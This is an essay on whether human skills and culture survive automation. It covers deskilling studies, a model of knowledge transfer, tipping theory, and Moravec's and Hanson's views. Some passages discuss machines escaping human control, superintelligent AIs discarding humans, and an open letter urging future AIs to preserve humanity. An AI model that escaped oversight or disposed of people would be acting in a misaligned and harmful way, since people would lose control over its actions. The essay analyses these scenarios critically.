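The study was observational and covered only three months either side of the change. If attention was the problem, the doctors had not forgotten what an adenoma looks like and could still teach trainees to recognise one. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, though these were rare. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal". In an article on AI and doctors' thinking, the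 Association of American Medical Colleges concluded that there is little evidence so far of widespread deskilling among professionals.

### Learners who never acquire it

Adam Rodman, a doctor in Boston, is more worried about medical students. In The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025), he uses the term "never-skilling" for the risk that they may come to rely on AI before they have developed the skill. This is also the greater danger in Henrich's model, because a generation that never learns a skill leaves nobody for the next one to copy, while an experienced doctor whose skills decline is only one less good person to copy.

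The best experiment so far is in software. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a set of tools for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

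The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. The biggest difference was in finding and diagnosing faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into an average of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them themselves.

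People used the assistant in very different ways. Four programmers who had it write everything finished quickest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about as well as the people without AI. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin also tested only one library for about an hour, and they told people to work as fast as possible for a flat fee. Someone who needed Trio for their job might have taken more trouble. (In two earlier pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.)

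Other experiments also suggest that the kind of help matters. Yao describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school pupils with ordinary ChatGPT got marks 48% higher in maths practice but 17% lower in an exam without it. Pupils whose AI tutor gave hints did better in practice without doing worse in the exam. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last round, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. But struggling people may have been more likely to ask, so the AI may not have caused all of the difference.

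Yao looked for effects over years rather than hours, using the records of 10,419 people who practised on the competitive programming website Codeforces. He could not see who used AI, so he relied on signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, people who showed these signs more strongly improved more slowly. A typical difference in the strength of the signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear effect among people who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with higher team scores. Yao thinks these people used AI to practise more effectively, while many of the others used it to avoid practising. That is plausible, but solving a problem at the first attempt can also be a sign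 of skill, so the measure is hard to interpret.

Some results are more encouraging. The newsletter The Signal reports a trial in which David Autor and colleagues gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers for three months, then tested everyone without it. Those who had used AI did better than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Senior lawyers accounted for the gain. Junior lawyers did not improve on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes an experiment in which students who used AI early in a task did better later without it, although the researchers had feared they would do worse. Yao also mentions call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, were still faster than before they first used it.

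People who let AI do the work learn less, at least in the short run, but people who use it for explanations or feedback can learn as much as before or more. Nobody knows how common each kind of use is across a whole profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while companies' data on AI use cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learn. The results for the patent lawyers are still a reason for concern, because the senior lawyers had built up their skill before they had AI. If that is why they benefited, the next generation of senior lawyers may benefit less.

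### Does it matter if a machine has the skill?

When a machine does a job better than any person can, the human skill loses much of its use, but some skills are still useful for checking the machine and for restoring the ability if the machine fails. For many other skills, it is probably right to spend the learning time on something else. Few people, for example, regret that they can't work out square roots by hand.

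A person can be a useful check on a machine without being as good as it is. Suppose an AI misses five of every 100 adenomas and a doctor working alone misses 25. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss only about one in 100, because the doctor catches three-quarters of what the AI overlooks. If the doctor has stopped looking, or never learned how to, they miss all five. The benefit is smaller if the doctor and the AI tend to overlook the same growths. A second AI could do the checking instead, but it may miss the same growths as the first if both learned from the same images.

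As machines improve, people have fewer mistakes to catch, and eventually checking may not be worth doing. But somebody has to find out that the machine has become that good, which requires a way to recognise its mistakes without relying on it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who used AI were weakest at diagnosing faults, the skill a person most needs when checking a machine's code.

A skill doesn't help if people don't use it. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice available to half of the doctors, and that half scored significantly lower. They knew enough medicine to practise, but many apparently trusted the advice over their own judgement. Hospitals that want doctors to check AI diagnoses might do better to have them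 record their own diagnosis before they see the machine's.

The other use is recovery when a machine stops working because of a power failure or a cyberattack, or because the company that runs it closes. People may then need the skill at once, and relearning can be slow. Henrich describes the Banks Islands in the Pacific, where people lost the ability to make canoes and went without them for a time, even though they had plenty of wood and, being surrounded by sea, good reason to want good canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century people on the largest island were gradually learning to make them again, but the new canoes were cruder than the old ones and could not travel beyond the nearby islands.

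A society that has kept good records should find it easier to recover a lost skill, and a working machine could teach the skill to people. Losing a human skill is therefore most dangerous when people would need it because the machine had failed, and would need it too soon to spend years relearning it. This applies to surgery and running a power grid, but mostly not to tax accounting. A few retired experts would not be enough to preserve skills like surgery, because they would also need people to teach. Judging by Henrich's model, a hard skill could need hundreds of learners.

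## Whether speed itself increases the loss

People would eventually stop practising many skills whether machines took over most skilled work within five years or over a century. Tyler's argument therefore needs a reason why the faster change would lose more of what people know. His only suggestion was that a slower takeover would involve fewer accidents. A fast takeover probably would cause more accidents if it were rushed, but it might not if enough people worked on it carefully, just as ten careful packers could pack up a house in an afternoon without breaking the plates that one hurried person might.

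### Four meanings of "speed"

A "fast" transition could mean one that starts soon, takes only a few years, has old and new carriers working side by side only briefly, or involves steps that nobody can undo.

A later start gives people more time to record what they know, although some of that knowledge would disappear during the wait. It doesn't make the transition itself any longer, so a takeover that began in 2100 could still be over by 2105.

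The length of the whole transition can also be a poor guide to the overlap period. A pottery company might automate one of its 50 workshops each year and dismiss the potters there on the day the machines arrive. The change would take 50 years, but nobody who knew a particular kiln would be around to notice what the machines did wrong with it. If a competitor automated all its workshops in five years but kept its potters on throughout, they would have much longer to spot mistakes, even though the transition was ten times as fast.

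The ability to undo a step matters most when mistakes take a long time to appear. A town that installs electric pumps but keeps its hand pumps can go back to them after a power failure. Skills become harder to recover each year as the people who remember them grow old. Film studios recovered the moving camera within a few years, while the people who had used it were still working.

Tyler was probably thinking of the length of the transition. If so, his claim depends on a longer transition giving each skill or custom a longer overlap, which is likely but not guaranteed.

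### A race between transfer and abandonment

A simple model shows what the claim about speed assumes. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The old carriers hold many items of useful information, and one of two things happens to each item. Either somebody transfers it to machines, at a rate of *r* per year, or people abandon it first, at a rate of 1/*T*, where *T* is the length of the transition in years. The share saved is the transfer rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

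share saved = *r* / (*r* + 1/*T*) = *rT* / (1 + *rT*)

If *r* is 0.1 a year, an item would wait an average of ten years for its transfer if nobody abandoned it. The share of items saved is then 5% for a transition of six months, 33% for five years, 83% for 50 years and 98% for 500 years. In this model, slowing down helps most when transfer and abandonment happen at similar rates. Lengthening the transition from five years to 50 saves another 50% of the items, compared with only 15% for going from 50 years to 500.

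These figures support Tyler, but only because *r* stays the same at every transition speed. The machines that speed up the transition could also speed up the transfer. If *r* is 5/*T*, a transition ten times as fast comes with transfer ten times as fast, and the share saved is 83% at any speed. If transfer speeds up by more than the transition does, the faster transition saves more. With *r* at 2 a year, for example, a five-year transition saves 91%.

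The dispute is therefore about whether transfer keeps pace with the transition. The answer may differ between kinds of information, and an overall figure can hide this. Suppose transfer keeps pace for 90% of the items but stays at 0.1 a year for the rest. Shortening the transition from 50 years to five lowers the total saved only from 83% to 78%, but two-thirds of the slow items are lost.

### Steps that machines cannot hurry

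Transferring a practice to machines requires noticing it, recording it and checking that the machine's version works. Machines could do much of the recording quickly, since they can interview thousands of people at once in many languages. But checking often has to wait for events outside the machine.

Suppose transferring a farming method takes ten years, eight to find and interview farmers and two to grow trial crops. If machines did the first part 100 times as fast, it would take about a month, but the crops would still take two years, so the whole job would be only about five times as fast. In the model, *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.48, so a five-year transition saves 71% instead of 33%, but a six-month transition still saves only 19%. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

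People can sometimes get around a slow step by working in several places. In the 1940s the plant breeder Norman Borlaug got two generations of wheat a year by growing one crop in the highlands of central Mexico and the next in the north-west. The same approach can help with rare disasters. If a region has a one in 30 chance of a severe drought each year, an overlap of 50 years has an 82% chance of including at least one, but an overlap of five years has only a 16% chance. Watching ten regions for five years also gives an 82% chance, if their droughts are unrelated. But a drought in one region would not test what people in another region know about their own waterholes.

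Scientists designed Moderna's Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but it did not receive emergency authorisation in the United States until December. Most of that time went on manufacturing and trials. Enrolling about 30,000 volunteers in the final trial shortened the wait for enough cases to judge whether the vaccine worked. But nobody could learn within a year whether the protection would last for five years, however many volunteers enrolled.

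It also takes a couple of decades to learn how a way of bringing up children affects the kind of parents they become, even with a million children to study. Similarly, the harm from a shortcut in a practice like processing manioc may take years to appear.

A fast transition could avoid some of these delays by recording everything first and checking it later. Storage is cheap, and a recording made in a hurry can be tested decades later. This is probably the best answer to Tyler's worry, but the recording has to contain the information the test will require. If a machine finds a gap 20 years later, the practitioner can fill it only if she is still alive and remembers. Speed is therefore most dangerous for practices whose value becomes clear slowly or rarely and whose important details nobody has noticed.

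### Systems that fall too far behind

The model assumes that people abandon things at a steady rate. Some systems instead cope well with change up to a certain speed and then fail suddenly. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, called this rate-dependent tipping, and later work often calls it rate-induced tipping. For example, a marble stays in a bowl that slides slowly across a table, but a quick jerk sends it over the rim, even though the bowl keeps its shape and ends up in the same place.

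In the simplest version of their theory, a system keeps moving towards an equilibrium that itself moves at a steady speed *v*. If the system closes the gap at a rate *m*, it ends up following at a distance of *v*/*m*. It tips if the gap exceeds some limit *R*. With *m* at 0.2 a year and *R* at 8, an equilibrium that moves one unit a year ends up five units ahead, so the system does not tip. At two units a year, the gap grows towards ten, and the system tips when the gap passes eight.

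Ashwin and colleagues also found the effect in a very simple model of the Earth's climate. They smoothly changed the numbers that control how much sunlight the planet reflects at a given temperature, using the same starting and finishing values each time. When the rate of change was 0.18, the temperature left its equilibrium for a while and then returned, but at 0.19 it never returned. The equilibrium remained stable throughout, so only the speed of the change made the difference.

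According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), ecologists have observed in several studies that an ecological system can withstand a slow change but shift to a different state when the change is fast enough.

An institution could fail in this way. For example, a council of farmers might renegotiate its rules for sharing water once a year. If machines take 50 years to change what the farmers grow, the council can adjust the rules a little each year. If the same change takes five years, the rules may become so unfair that farmers stop obeying them, the council collapses, and its members' experience of settling disputes is lost. The analogy is much weaker for a recipe or a genome sequence in a database, because neither has to keep adjusting to survive.

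Even in the mathematics, slower change is not always safer, because a system can also tip when conditions pass a threshold beyond which its equilibrium no longer exists. Going slowly then only postpones the tipping, and Ashwin and colleagues point out that a system may escape it if conditions change fast enough. Some systems could therefore have a range of safe speeds, with a risk of tipping above and below it. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) describes models in which a system goes past a threshold for a limited time and then recovers. A short period without experienced water engineers might likewise be survivable, while a long one might not.

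Moderate slowing may also achieve very little. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) found that modelled ecological networks sometimes avoided tipping only when the rate of change fell almost to zero. The theory gives a reason to expect that some human institutions have a critical speed, but nobody can yet calculate it because nobody has measured *m* or *R* for an institution.

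### Populations chasing a moving target

Biologists have a more developed theory of critical speeds, based on work that Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published in 1993. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain it in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*. The best value of some trait, such as the date when birds lay their eggs, shifts steadily as the climate warms. At first the population hardly evolves, because a small mismatch does little harm. As the mismatch grows, selection becomes stronger and evolution speeds up, until the trait changes as fast as the best value does and lags behind it by a constant amount.

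A population that lags behind a moving target survives if its members can still replace themselves at that distance. The burden of lagging grows roughly with the square of the target's speed, so doubling the speed imposes about four times the burden. Above a critical speed, the average number of surviving offspring per individual falls below one. The population then shrinks and loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution and leaves it even further behind. The critical speed is higher for populations with more genetic variation and faster potential growth.

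Earlier estimates suggested that populations can rarely sustain more than about 0.1 standard deviations of change per generation, and Kopp and Matuszewski thought this was probably right. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) estimated a lower limit in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species. Only 5% kept up with their environment for 240,000 generations, and those typically changed by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Allowing for the survivors' unusually high mutation rates, the researchers put the usual limit at 0.02–0.04 standard deviations or less.

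A human population changing by 3% of a standard deviation per generation would need about 1,000 years to change by one standard deviation. A 50-year transition lasts less than two human generations, so for human genes it would be almost as abrupt as a five-year one. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that slowing the transition by a few decades would let human genes adapt to machines.

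Models that let individuals adjust are a more helpful analogy for culture, because people can change what they do within a lifetime. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, modelled critical rates of environmental change while allowing for individuals' adjustment as they develop. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that such flexibility usually raises the critical rate, because the target in effect moves more slowly for a population whose members can adjust without evolving. But flexibility can also reduce fitness, and can make extinction more likely if the signals that individuals respond to are unreliable.

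Outside help can also allow a population to survive faster change. Pagel and colleagues mention laboratory fruit flies that changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations, several times the rate they consider sustainable in the wild. This was possible because the experimenters rebuilt the population after each round of selection, in which they typically discarded 80–95% of the flies. Similarly, a government could pay for apprentices in a craft that would otherwise die out.

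The analogy has a more basic limit, because the critical rate applies to change that continues indefinitely. Kopp and Matuszewski note that after a single sudden change, a population may shrink at first and then recover, if it was large and the change was not too great. A fast transition followed by a century of little change could therefore do less damage than the theory of a moving target suggests, but the machines would probably keep changing after they took over.

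### Useful intermediate steps

Experiments with bacteria show another way speed can matter. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes how Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and two colleagues exposed hundreds of populations of *E. coli* to an antibiotic, raising the dose gradually, moderately or rapidly. When the dose rises slowly, more bacteria survive and have a chance to produce a helpful mutation, but the team also wanted to know which mutations the survivors had.

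Many survivors of the slower increases had several mutations. The researchers separated these by genetic engineering and found that some protected the bacteria only at low doses. These mutations could not save a population from the highest dose by themselves, but they allowed further mutations to do so. Bacteria that met the highest dose abruptly had no chance to evolve resistance in these two steps.

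Partly automated work could be a similar intermediate step. A pottery machine that still needs a potter beside it gives the company a reason to employ her, and she corrects the machine whenever it goes wrong. Each correction passes on something that she might never have mentioned in an interview. If a company goes straight from hand-made pots to full automation, nobody collects those corrections. While the intermediate stage lasts, the potter's wages for making pots also pay for the transfer of her knowledge. The bacterial example is the best biological parallel for Tyler's claim, because it explains how a slower route can reach outcomes that a faster one can't. But engineers, unlike bacteria, can plan a step that brings no immediate benefit. They could pay the potter to correct the machine even if they no longer needed her to make pots.

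### Extinctions in the fossil record

Rothman and Petrovskii (2026), in *Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction*, tested the idea of critical speeds on a much larger scale. They assumed that species differ in how fast they can adapt and that a species dies out when it adapts too slowly. These assumptions predict an S-shaped curve, in which extinctions are rare when the environment changes slowly, rise steeply over a middle range of speeds and then level off. In the fossil record, extinctions above the normal background level follow such a curve when plotted against how fast the global carbon cycle changed.

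The transfer model produces the same shape if each step along the speed axis represents a tenfold increase. In both cases, the items or species start to fail at different speeds of change, not all at the same one. This makes it more plausible that a faster transition would destroy more of the old carriers, at least if customs vary in their resilience as species do. The comparison with extinctions doesn't show how much information could be transferred first, because nobody was copying information from the species that died out.

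### Mixing new lessons with old ones

Speed could also affect how much the new carriers retain. When an artificial neural network learns something new, it adjusts connections that also store earlier learning, so it can lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic interference. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on one list of word pairs and then on another that paired the same words differently. People who learn two such lists forget the first gradually and can still recall more than half of it after learning the second. The network forgot almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

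In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this problem to explain why the brain has two learning systems. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex absorbs them gradually, mixed with reminders of older knowledge. They illustrated the benefit of mixing with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. It learned more slowly when they interleaved the penguin with the earlier examples, but its other knowledge was hardly damaged.

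The network's old knowledge survived because it kept training on the old examples, not because it learned more slowly, since the learning rate was the same in both cases. A fast computer could run through the whole mixture in seconds if somebody had kept the examples. For machines, then, the result supports keeping old records and practitioners available during training, whether the transition takes five years or 50.

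The effect still appears in newer research. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that a network that learned only by changing its connections forgot earlier categories when it was trained on one category at a time, and did better when the examples were mixed. But a language model can also use information in its prompt without changing its connections, so it can take in something new without overwriting what it learned earlier.

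Other work limits the analogy further. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) revised the theory to allow the neocortex to learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. People also sometimes learn better by studying one pattern at a time than by mixing them. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* concerns such a case, although a standard network trained the same way showed catastrophic interference. Machines that already know a lot about cooking should find it easy to add one more bread recipe, but a custom that contradicts most of what they have learned would need more care.

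### Hanson's car

Hanson applies the idea of a critical speed to civilisation. In *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, he compares genetic evolution to a sturdy tricycle and cultural evolution to a new and unreliable sports car. A driver can stay on the road only by noticing each bend and steering in time. This is easy at low speed, but a fast car may reach a bend before the driver notices it.

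Hanson compares humanity to the driver of a car, who "sees" the road mainly through selection among different cultures. According to *Our Big Oops*, three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly independent peasant cultures, and the human population took about a thousand years to double. When a culture adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it after war, famine or disease. Now the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, a single elite culture dominates, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson concludes that the car is going much faster while the driver sees less and has lost the power steering.

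He makes an exception for techniques. People can try a new way of fishing or building a hut and soon see whether it works, so innovation in technology and business continues at a record rate. They need much longer to judge a change in norms about family, work or death. This fits the earlier point about steps that machines can't hurry, and suggests a fast transition would put norms at greater risk than techniques.

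Hanson's evidence for the collapse he fears is less convincing. He regards falling fertility as the strongest sign that culture has become maladaptive, but people may have smaller families because they want them. He also gives too little credit to ways of detecting harmful changes before a culture dies out. For example, researchers can compare how children fare under different family policies, although they may have to wait for the children to grow up.

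A car with good headlights and brakes can safely go faster than one without them. Likewise, how fast a civilisation can safely change depends on how well it can detect and respond to problems. Machines could help by detecting problems earlier. Hanson thinks they could also restore some competition between cultures, but only if they were free to develop their own cultures independently of human ones.

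### Whether societies now adapt faster

Some people reject the idea that change can leave a society behind, because it treats the speed of adaptation as fixed. They argue that societies now detect problems and respond to them faster than they used to. Matches made with white phosphorus, invented around 1830, destroyed factory workers' jaws, and most countries took about 80 years to ban them. Luminous paint containing radium caused similar injuries from the 1910s onwards, but manufacturers had stopped using it by about 1970. More recently, scientists worked out that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer before this caused widespread harm, and governments agreed to phase them out.

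These cases show that adaptation can speed up, although a few examples can't establish a trend. In each case, people noticed a harm. The loss of a practice may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and better monitoring helps only if somebody knows what to monitor. For losses that do show up quickly, the optimists have a good case that a modern society could handle a faster transition than any earlier one.

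Bordonaba-Bosque, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Change and Cultural Evolution*, argue that the amount people can learn and remember has stayed roughly constant while the industrial economies have often doubled, or nearly doubled, in size with each generation. Each generation therefore inherits one set of products, habits and ideas and creates another of about the same size. Because people can't take in any more than before, the new set displaces much of the old one, and the share of the past that still influences people falls by about half every 30 years.

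The halving is a rough inference from economic growth, not a direct measurement. A falling share of attention is also different from a loss of information. Bordonaba-Bosque and colleagues say that much of the displaced culture lies dormant in libraries and archives, where a machine could read it. But their argument is plausible for skills that survive only while people practise them. Someone who spends her evenings learning to use new machines has less time to learn pottery from her mother, and a faster transition would give her more machines to learn in the same time.

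## Whether machines would keep what they inherit

Information that reaches the machines can still be lost. Film studios lost most of the silent films in their own vaults, largely because nobody expected the films to earn any more money. Moravec thought intelligent machines would have better reasons to look after what they inherited. Machines already produce and pass on a good deal of human culture, which gives some early evidence of how well they preserve it.

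### Moravec's optimism

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that "very little need be lost" when machines take over from people. He thought the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how individual minds worked, and would benefit from doing so.

One of Moravec's reasons was that storage would be plentiful. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) estimated that a human brain would fit into 10¹⁵ bits, and a person with their immediate surroundings into 10¹⁸. A city of a million people would then take 10²⁴ bits. If every 100 atoms in the solar system stored one bit, there would be room for 10³⁰ such cities. Even if that figure were a trillion times too high, there would still be enough storage.

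Moravec (1989) also thought the information would be safer than it is now. He pointed out that genes and ideas often disappear when the conditions that produced them change. In *After Life*, he suggested moving everything the biosphere has learned into databanks spread through space. Whales and elephants would contribute their thoughts and skills, and the simplest organisms little more than their DNA.

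*After Life* also describes how a robot surgeon might move a human mind into a computer. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that simulates it, and corrects the program until its signals match those of the living tissue. The patient can press a button to switch between the two, and should notice no difference. The surgeon removes the layer only after this test, then moves on to the next one. Nobody can do this to a human brain, but it is a good design for a transfer. The original keeps working until the copy has passed a test, and nobody has to put the knowledge stored in the layer into words. A company that dismisses its potters on the day the machines arrive has no chance to test the machines against them.

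Moravec's best argument that machines would keep using what they inherit is in *The Age of Robots*. However intelligent they become, they will predict the future only poorly, especially where it involves things more complex than themselves, and prototypes reveal only short-term problems. They will therefore keep basic rules of behaviour that have worked for a long time, while redesigning almost everything else about themselves. He expected automated companies that had escaped human control to keep much of corporate law and to stay fairly honest, because a bad reputation is very damaging to something that lives for ever. Designs can also outlast their materials. Radio makers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors but kept the circuit design, and bridge builders replaced stone with iron but kept the arch.

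This gives us some reason to expect that machines would keep rules for trading and settling disputes, because they would face the same problems as people, but less reason to expect that they would keep everything else. Builders of iron bridges kept the arch because their bridges also had to stand up, but they had no use for the mason's skill in cutting stones to fit. Machines that don't eat would have just as little use for a way of making manioc safe. Moravec seems to have accepted this, writing in *The Universal Robot* that our biological heritage would be "safely stored in libraries at least", but would matter much less.

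His ideas still have followers. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where, according to one guest, the host told a group of people who worked in AI that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

### Studying humans to understand aliens

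Some people have argued on internet forums that even machines with no affection for humans would preserve them as objects of study. Machines that spread through space might one day have a dangerous encounter with aliens or machines that aliens had built, and human history would be one of the few clues to what either might be like. That history would be irreplaceable, and keeping it would take only a tiny share of the solar system's resources. The argument is meant to cover many superintelligent machines, though not all, including ones that share no human values. Even a machine that wanted only more gold atoms could have this reason to keep humans.

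*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a forum essay, extends this to everything complicated about human life. It treats learning as a form of compression, in which a mind finds patterns that let it represent the world more briefly. The essay argues that a machine can't discover new patterns by running its own simulations, because these only work out the consequences of what it already knows. It needs complexity from outside, and human civilisation is the richest known source. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would therefore leave people alone and watch them, in case something it learned helped it against a rival whose goal was to make screwdrivers.

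The claim about simulations is too strong. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, became better than any human. In a sense the rules of Go already contained everything it discovered, but its strategies were new and won games. Simulation might be just as fruitful in chemistry or engineering for a machine that knows the laws of physics. It would help much less with questions like how a particular village came to share its water, because the answer depends on what happened there.

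Even if machines want complexity, people may not be the best source of it. A commenter on the essay asked why a society of happy, undisturbed humans should be more informative than humans forced to work, or a species designed to be complex and obedient. The author replied that interference would contaminate the data, much as AI output contaminates the training of later AI. But the machines could learn about possible aliens by studying other machines, or by raising a few humans under controlled conditions. Each extra century of watching people would probably teach them less than the one before.

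### Why a good motive may not be enough

In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview for Wired, Moravec compared the machines' interest in humans to our interest in how life began. The comparison is more worrying than he intended, because hardly any evidence of the first organisms is left, and scientists became interested in them nearly four billion years too late to save it.

The same could happen in a transition to machines, on a much shorter timescale. A company automates its workshops to produce pots, and the machines it installs are designed to do the same. A machine civilisation with time to study history might come decades later, after the potters had died. Moravec told Platt that the machines could solve this problem by tracing the movements of atoms backwards until they had reconstructed the whole of human society. They would need to know where everything had gone, including light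 that left Earth long ago and that nothing can now catch up with, so they could recover only what had left traces within their reach.

Moravec added that the machines could use data compression to remove "the redundant stuff that isn't important". Removing exact repetitions is harmless because a computer can restore them, but removing unimportant material requires knowing what is important. The two-day wait before baking manioc bread, for example, could easily be mistaken for an unnecessary step. However, a machine with plenty of storage could keep everything it had recorded, and by Moravec's own figures it would have no reason to compress its records so heavily.

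A convincing model may also stop anyone from looking for the original. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec expected machines to replay human history many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic improvements. A machine with a lifelike simulation of a village kitchen might see no point in checking it against a real one. If it never checked, a mistake like the chopping board that Gemini added to recipes would become permanent once the last cook died.

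Moravec also gave an example of how something could survive the transfer and then be gradually lost. He imagined a human mind, copied perfectly into a computer, trying to earn a living among programs designed for their work. It would do badly, so it would save resources by dropping most of its simulated body, then replace some of its ways of thinking with better ones bought from the AIs, and so on until nothing human remained. An archive might still hold a copy of the original, but nobody would be living as that person any more. Similarly, a library could keep a perfect recording of a style of singing that no one still performs.

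Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, argued that how much of their inheritance machines keep using depends on how they replace humans. Brain emulations, detailed computer copies of particular people, would fit fairly easily into existing jobs, firms and legal systems. Ordinary robots that later replaced the emulations would have to fit into a society that had changed gradually. If robots replaced humans directly, the change would be more abrupt, and the robots might discard existing arrangements wholesale for ones that suited them better.

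Hanson expected emulations to arrive first, probably within a century, with ordinary AI taking two to four centuries at the pace he saw then. AI has advanced far faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But today's AI is less alien than the robots Hanson had in mind. Language models learn from human writing, and companies often put them into roles designed for people, where they answer emails and write reports. They fall somewhere between emulations and those robots, which perhaps gives existing institutions a better chance of surviving than his second route suggests.

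None of this would protect people themselves. Machines that had scanned everyone could get rid of them without losing much information, or could simulate human history, including all its wars and famines.

### Asking successors to keep their options open

Chakrabarti (2025) makes a more general case for preservation in an open letter to future AIs, hoping that they will read it as part of their training data. The letter updates one that James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote in 2023. Chakrabarti appeals to the AIs' interests and tries not to assume that they like humans.

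Much of the argument for preserving humans and their ecosystem rests on option value. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and some of what it learns may give it a reason to want them. It could act on that reason if it had kept them, but otherwise it would have to bring them back, which might take more resources than preserving them would have. The revived humans would also have good reason not to trust it. Chakrabarti asks any AI that is determined to go ahead anyway to make sure first that it can restore the Earth to its previous state.

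The argument is right that waiting is worth more when a decision is irreversible and new knowledge is on the way. But it favours the cheapest way of keeping the option open. Suppose that keeping a community of manioc growers costs 100 units, and that there is a 1% chance of needing what they know, with a loss of 5,000 if that knowledge is gone. The expected benefit is only 50, so a machine that cared about nothing else would not keep the community. If a detailed recording costs one unit and captures four-fifths of the benefit, making one would give the machine a net gain of 39. The argument therefore supports good archives more strongly than it supports living communities, unless those communities hold a lot that no recording can capture.

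The argument also works only for an agent that thinks before acting. The letter describes a single powerful AI deciding humanity's fate, whereas most of the losses covered so far came from many people who never considered the option value of what they were losing, as when studios lost their silent films.

### How machines already change culture

Culture needs more than archives to survive. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean culture that machines produce or pass on. They argue that machines are changing variation, transmission and selection, the three parts of cultural evolution.

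Machines add variation by trying things people would not. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that, by its own estimate, a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used nothing people had learned about the game and instead played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Machines can also combine ideas from communities that have never been in contact, because a single model can learn from far more languages and disciplines than any person can.

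A chatbot can serve as both a book and a teacher, which could reduce the errors people make when they learn from one another. Brinkmann and colleagues mention attempts to use language models to revive endangered languages. They also point out that people usually have to pass on short rules and theories because nobody could learn all the raw observations, while machines can pass on the observations themselves. That would be useful for causally opaque practices, where the explanation people hand down may leave out what matters. But if speakers of a language with little written material use models to polish their writing, the models may gradually remove what was distinctive about it.

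Selection perhaps matters most to the question of loss. Recommendation systems choose much of what people read and watch, and often favour whatever keeps them looking at the screen. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a finding that the "Who to follow" feature on X, then called Twitter, mainly benefited accounts that were already popular. A song that no system recommends can still sit on a server, but it may eventually be lost, as many silent films were after audiences stopped watching them. Researchers have proposed ways to design recommendation systems that favour variety instead.

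Brinkmann and colleagues call many of these effects tentative conjectures. One is that machines will increasingly learn from what other machines produce, making selection among machine-made works the main force in cultural evolution. Researchers have since studied how this kind of learning affects rare information.

### Model collapse

Model collapse happens when generative models get worse because they learn from the output of earlier models. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text the previous one had produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

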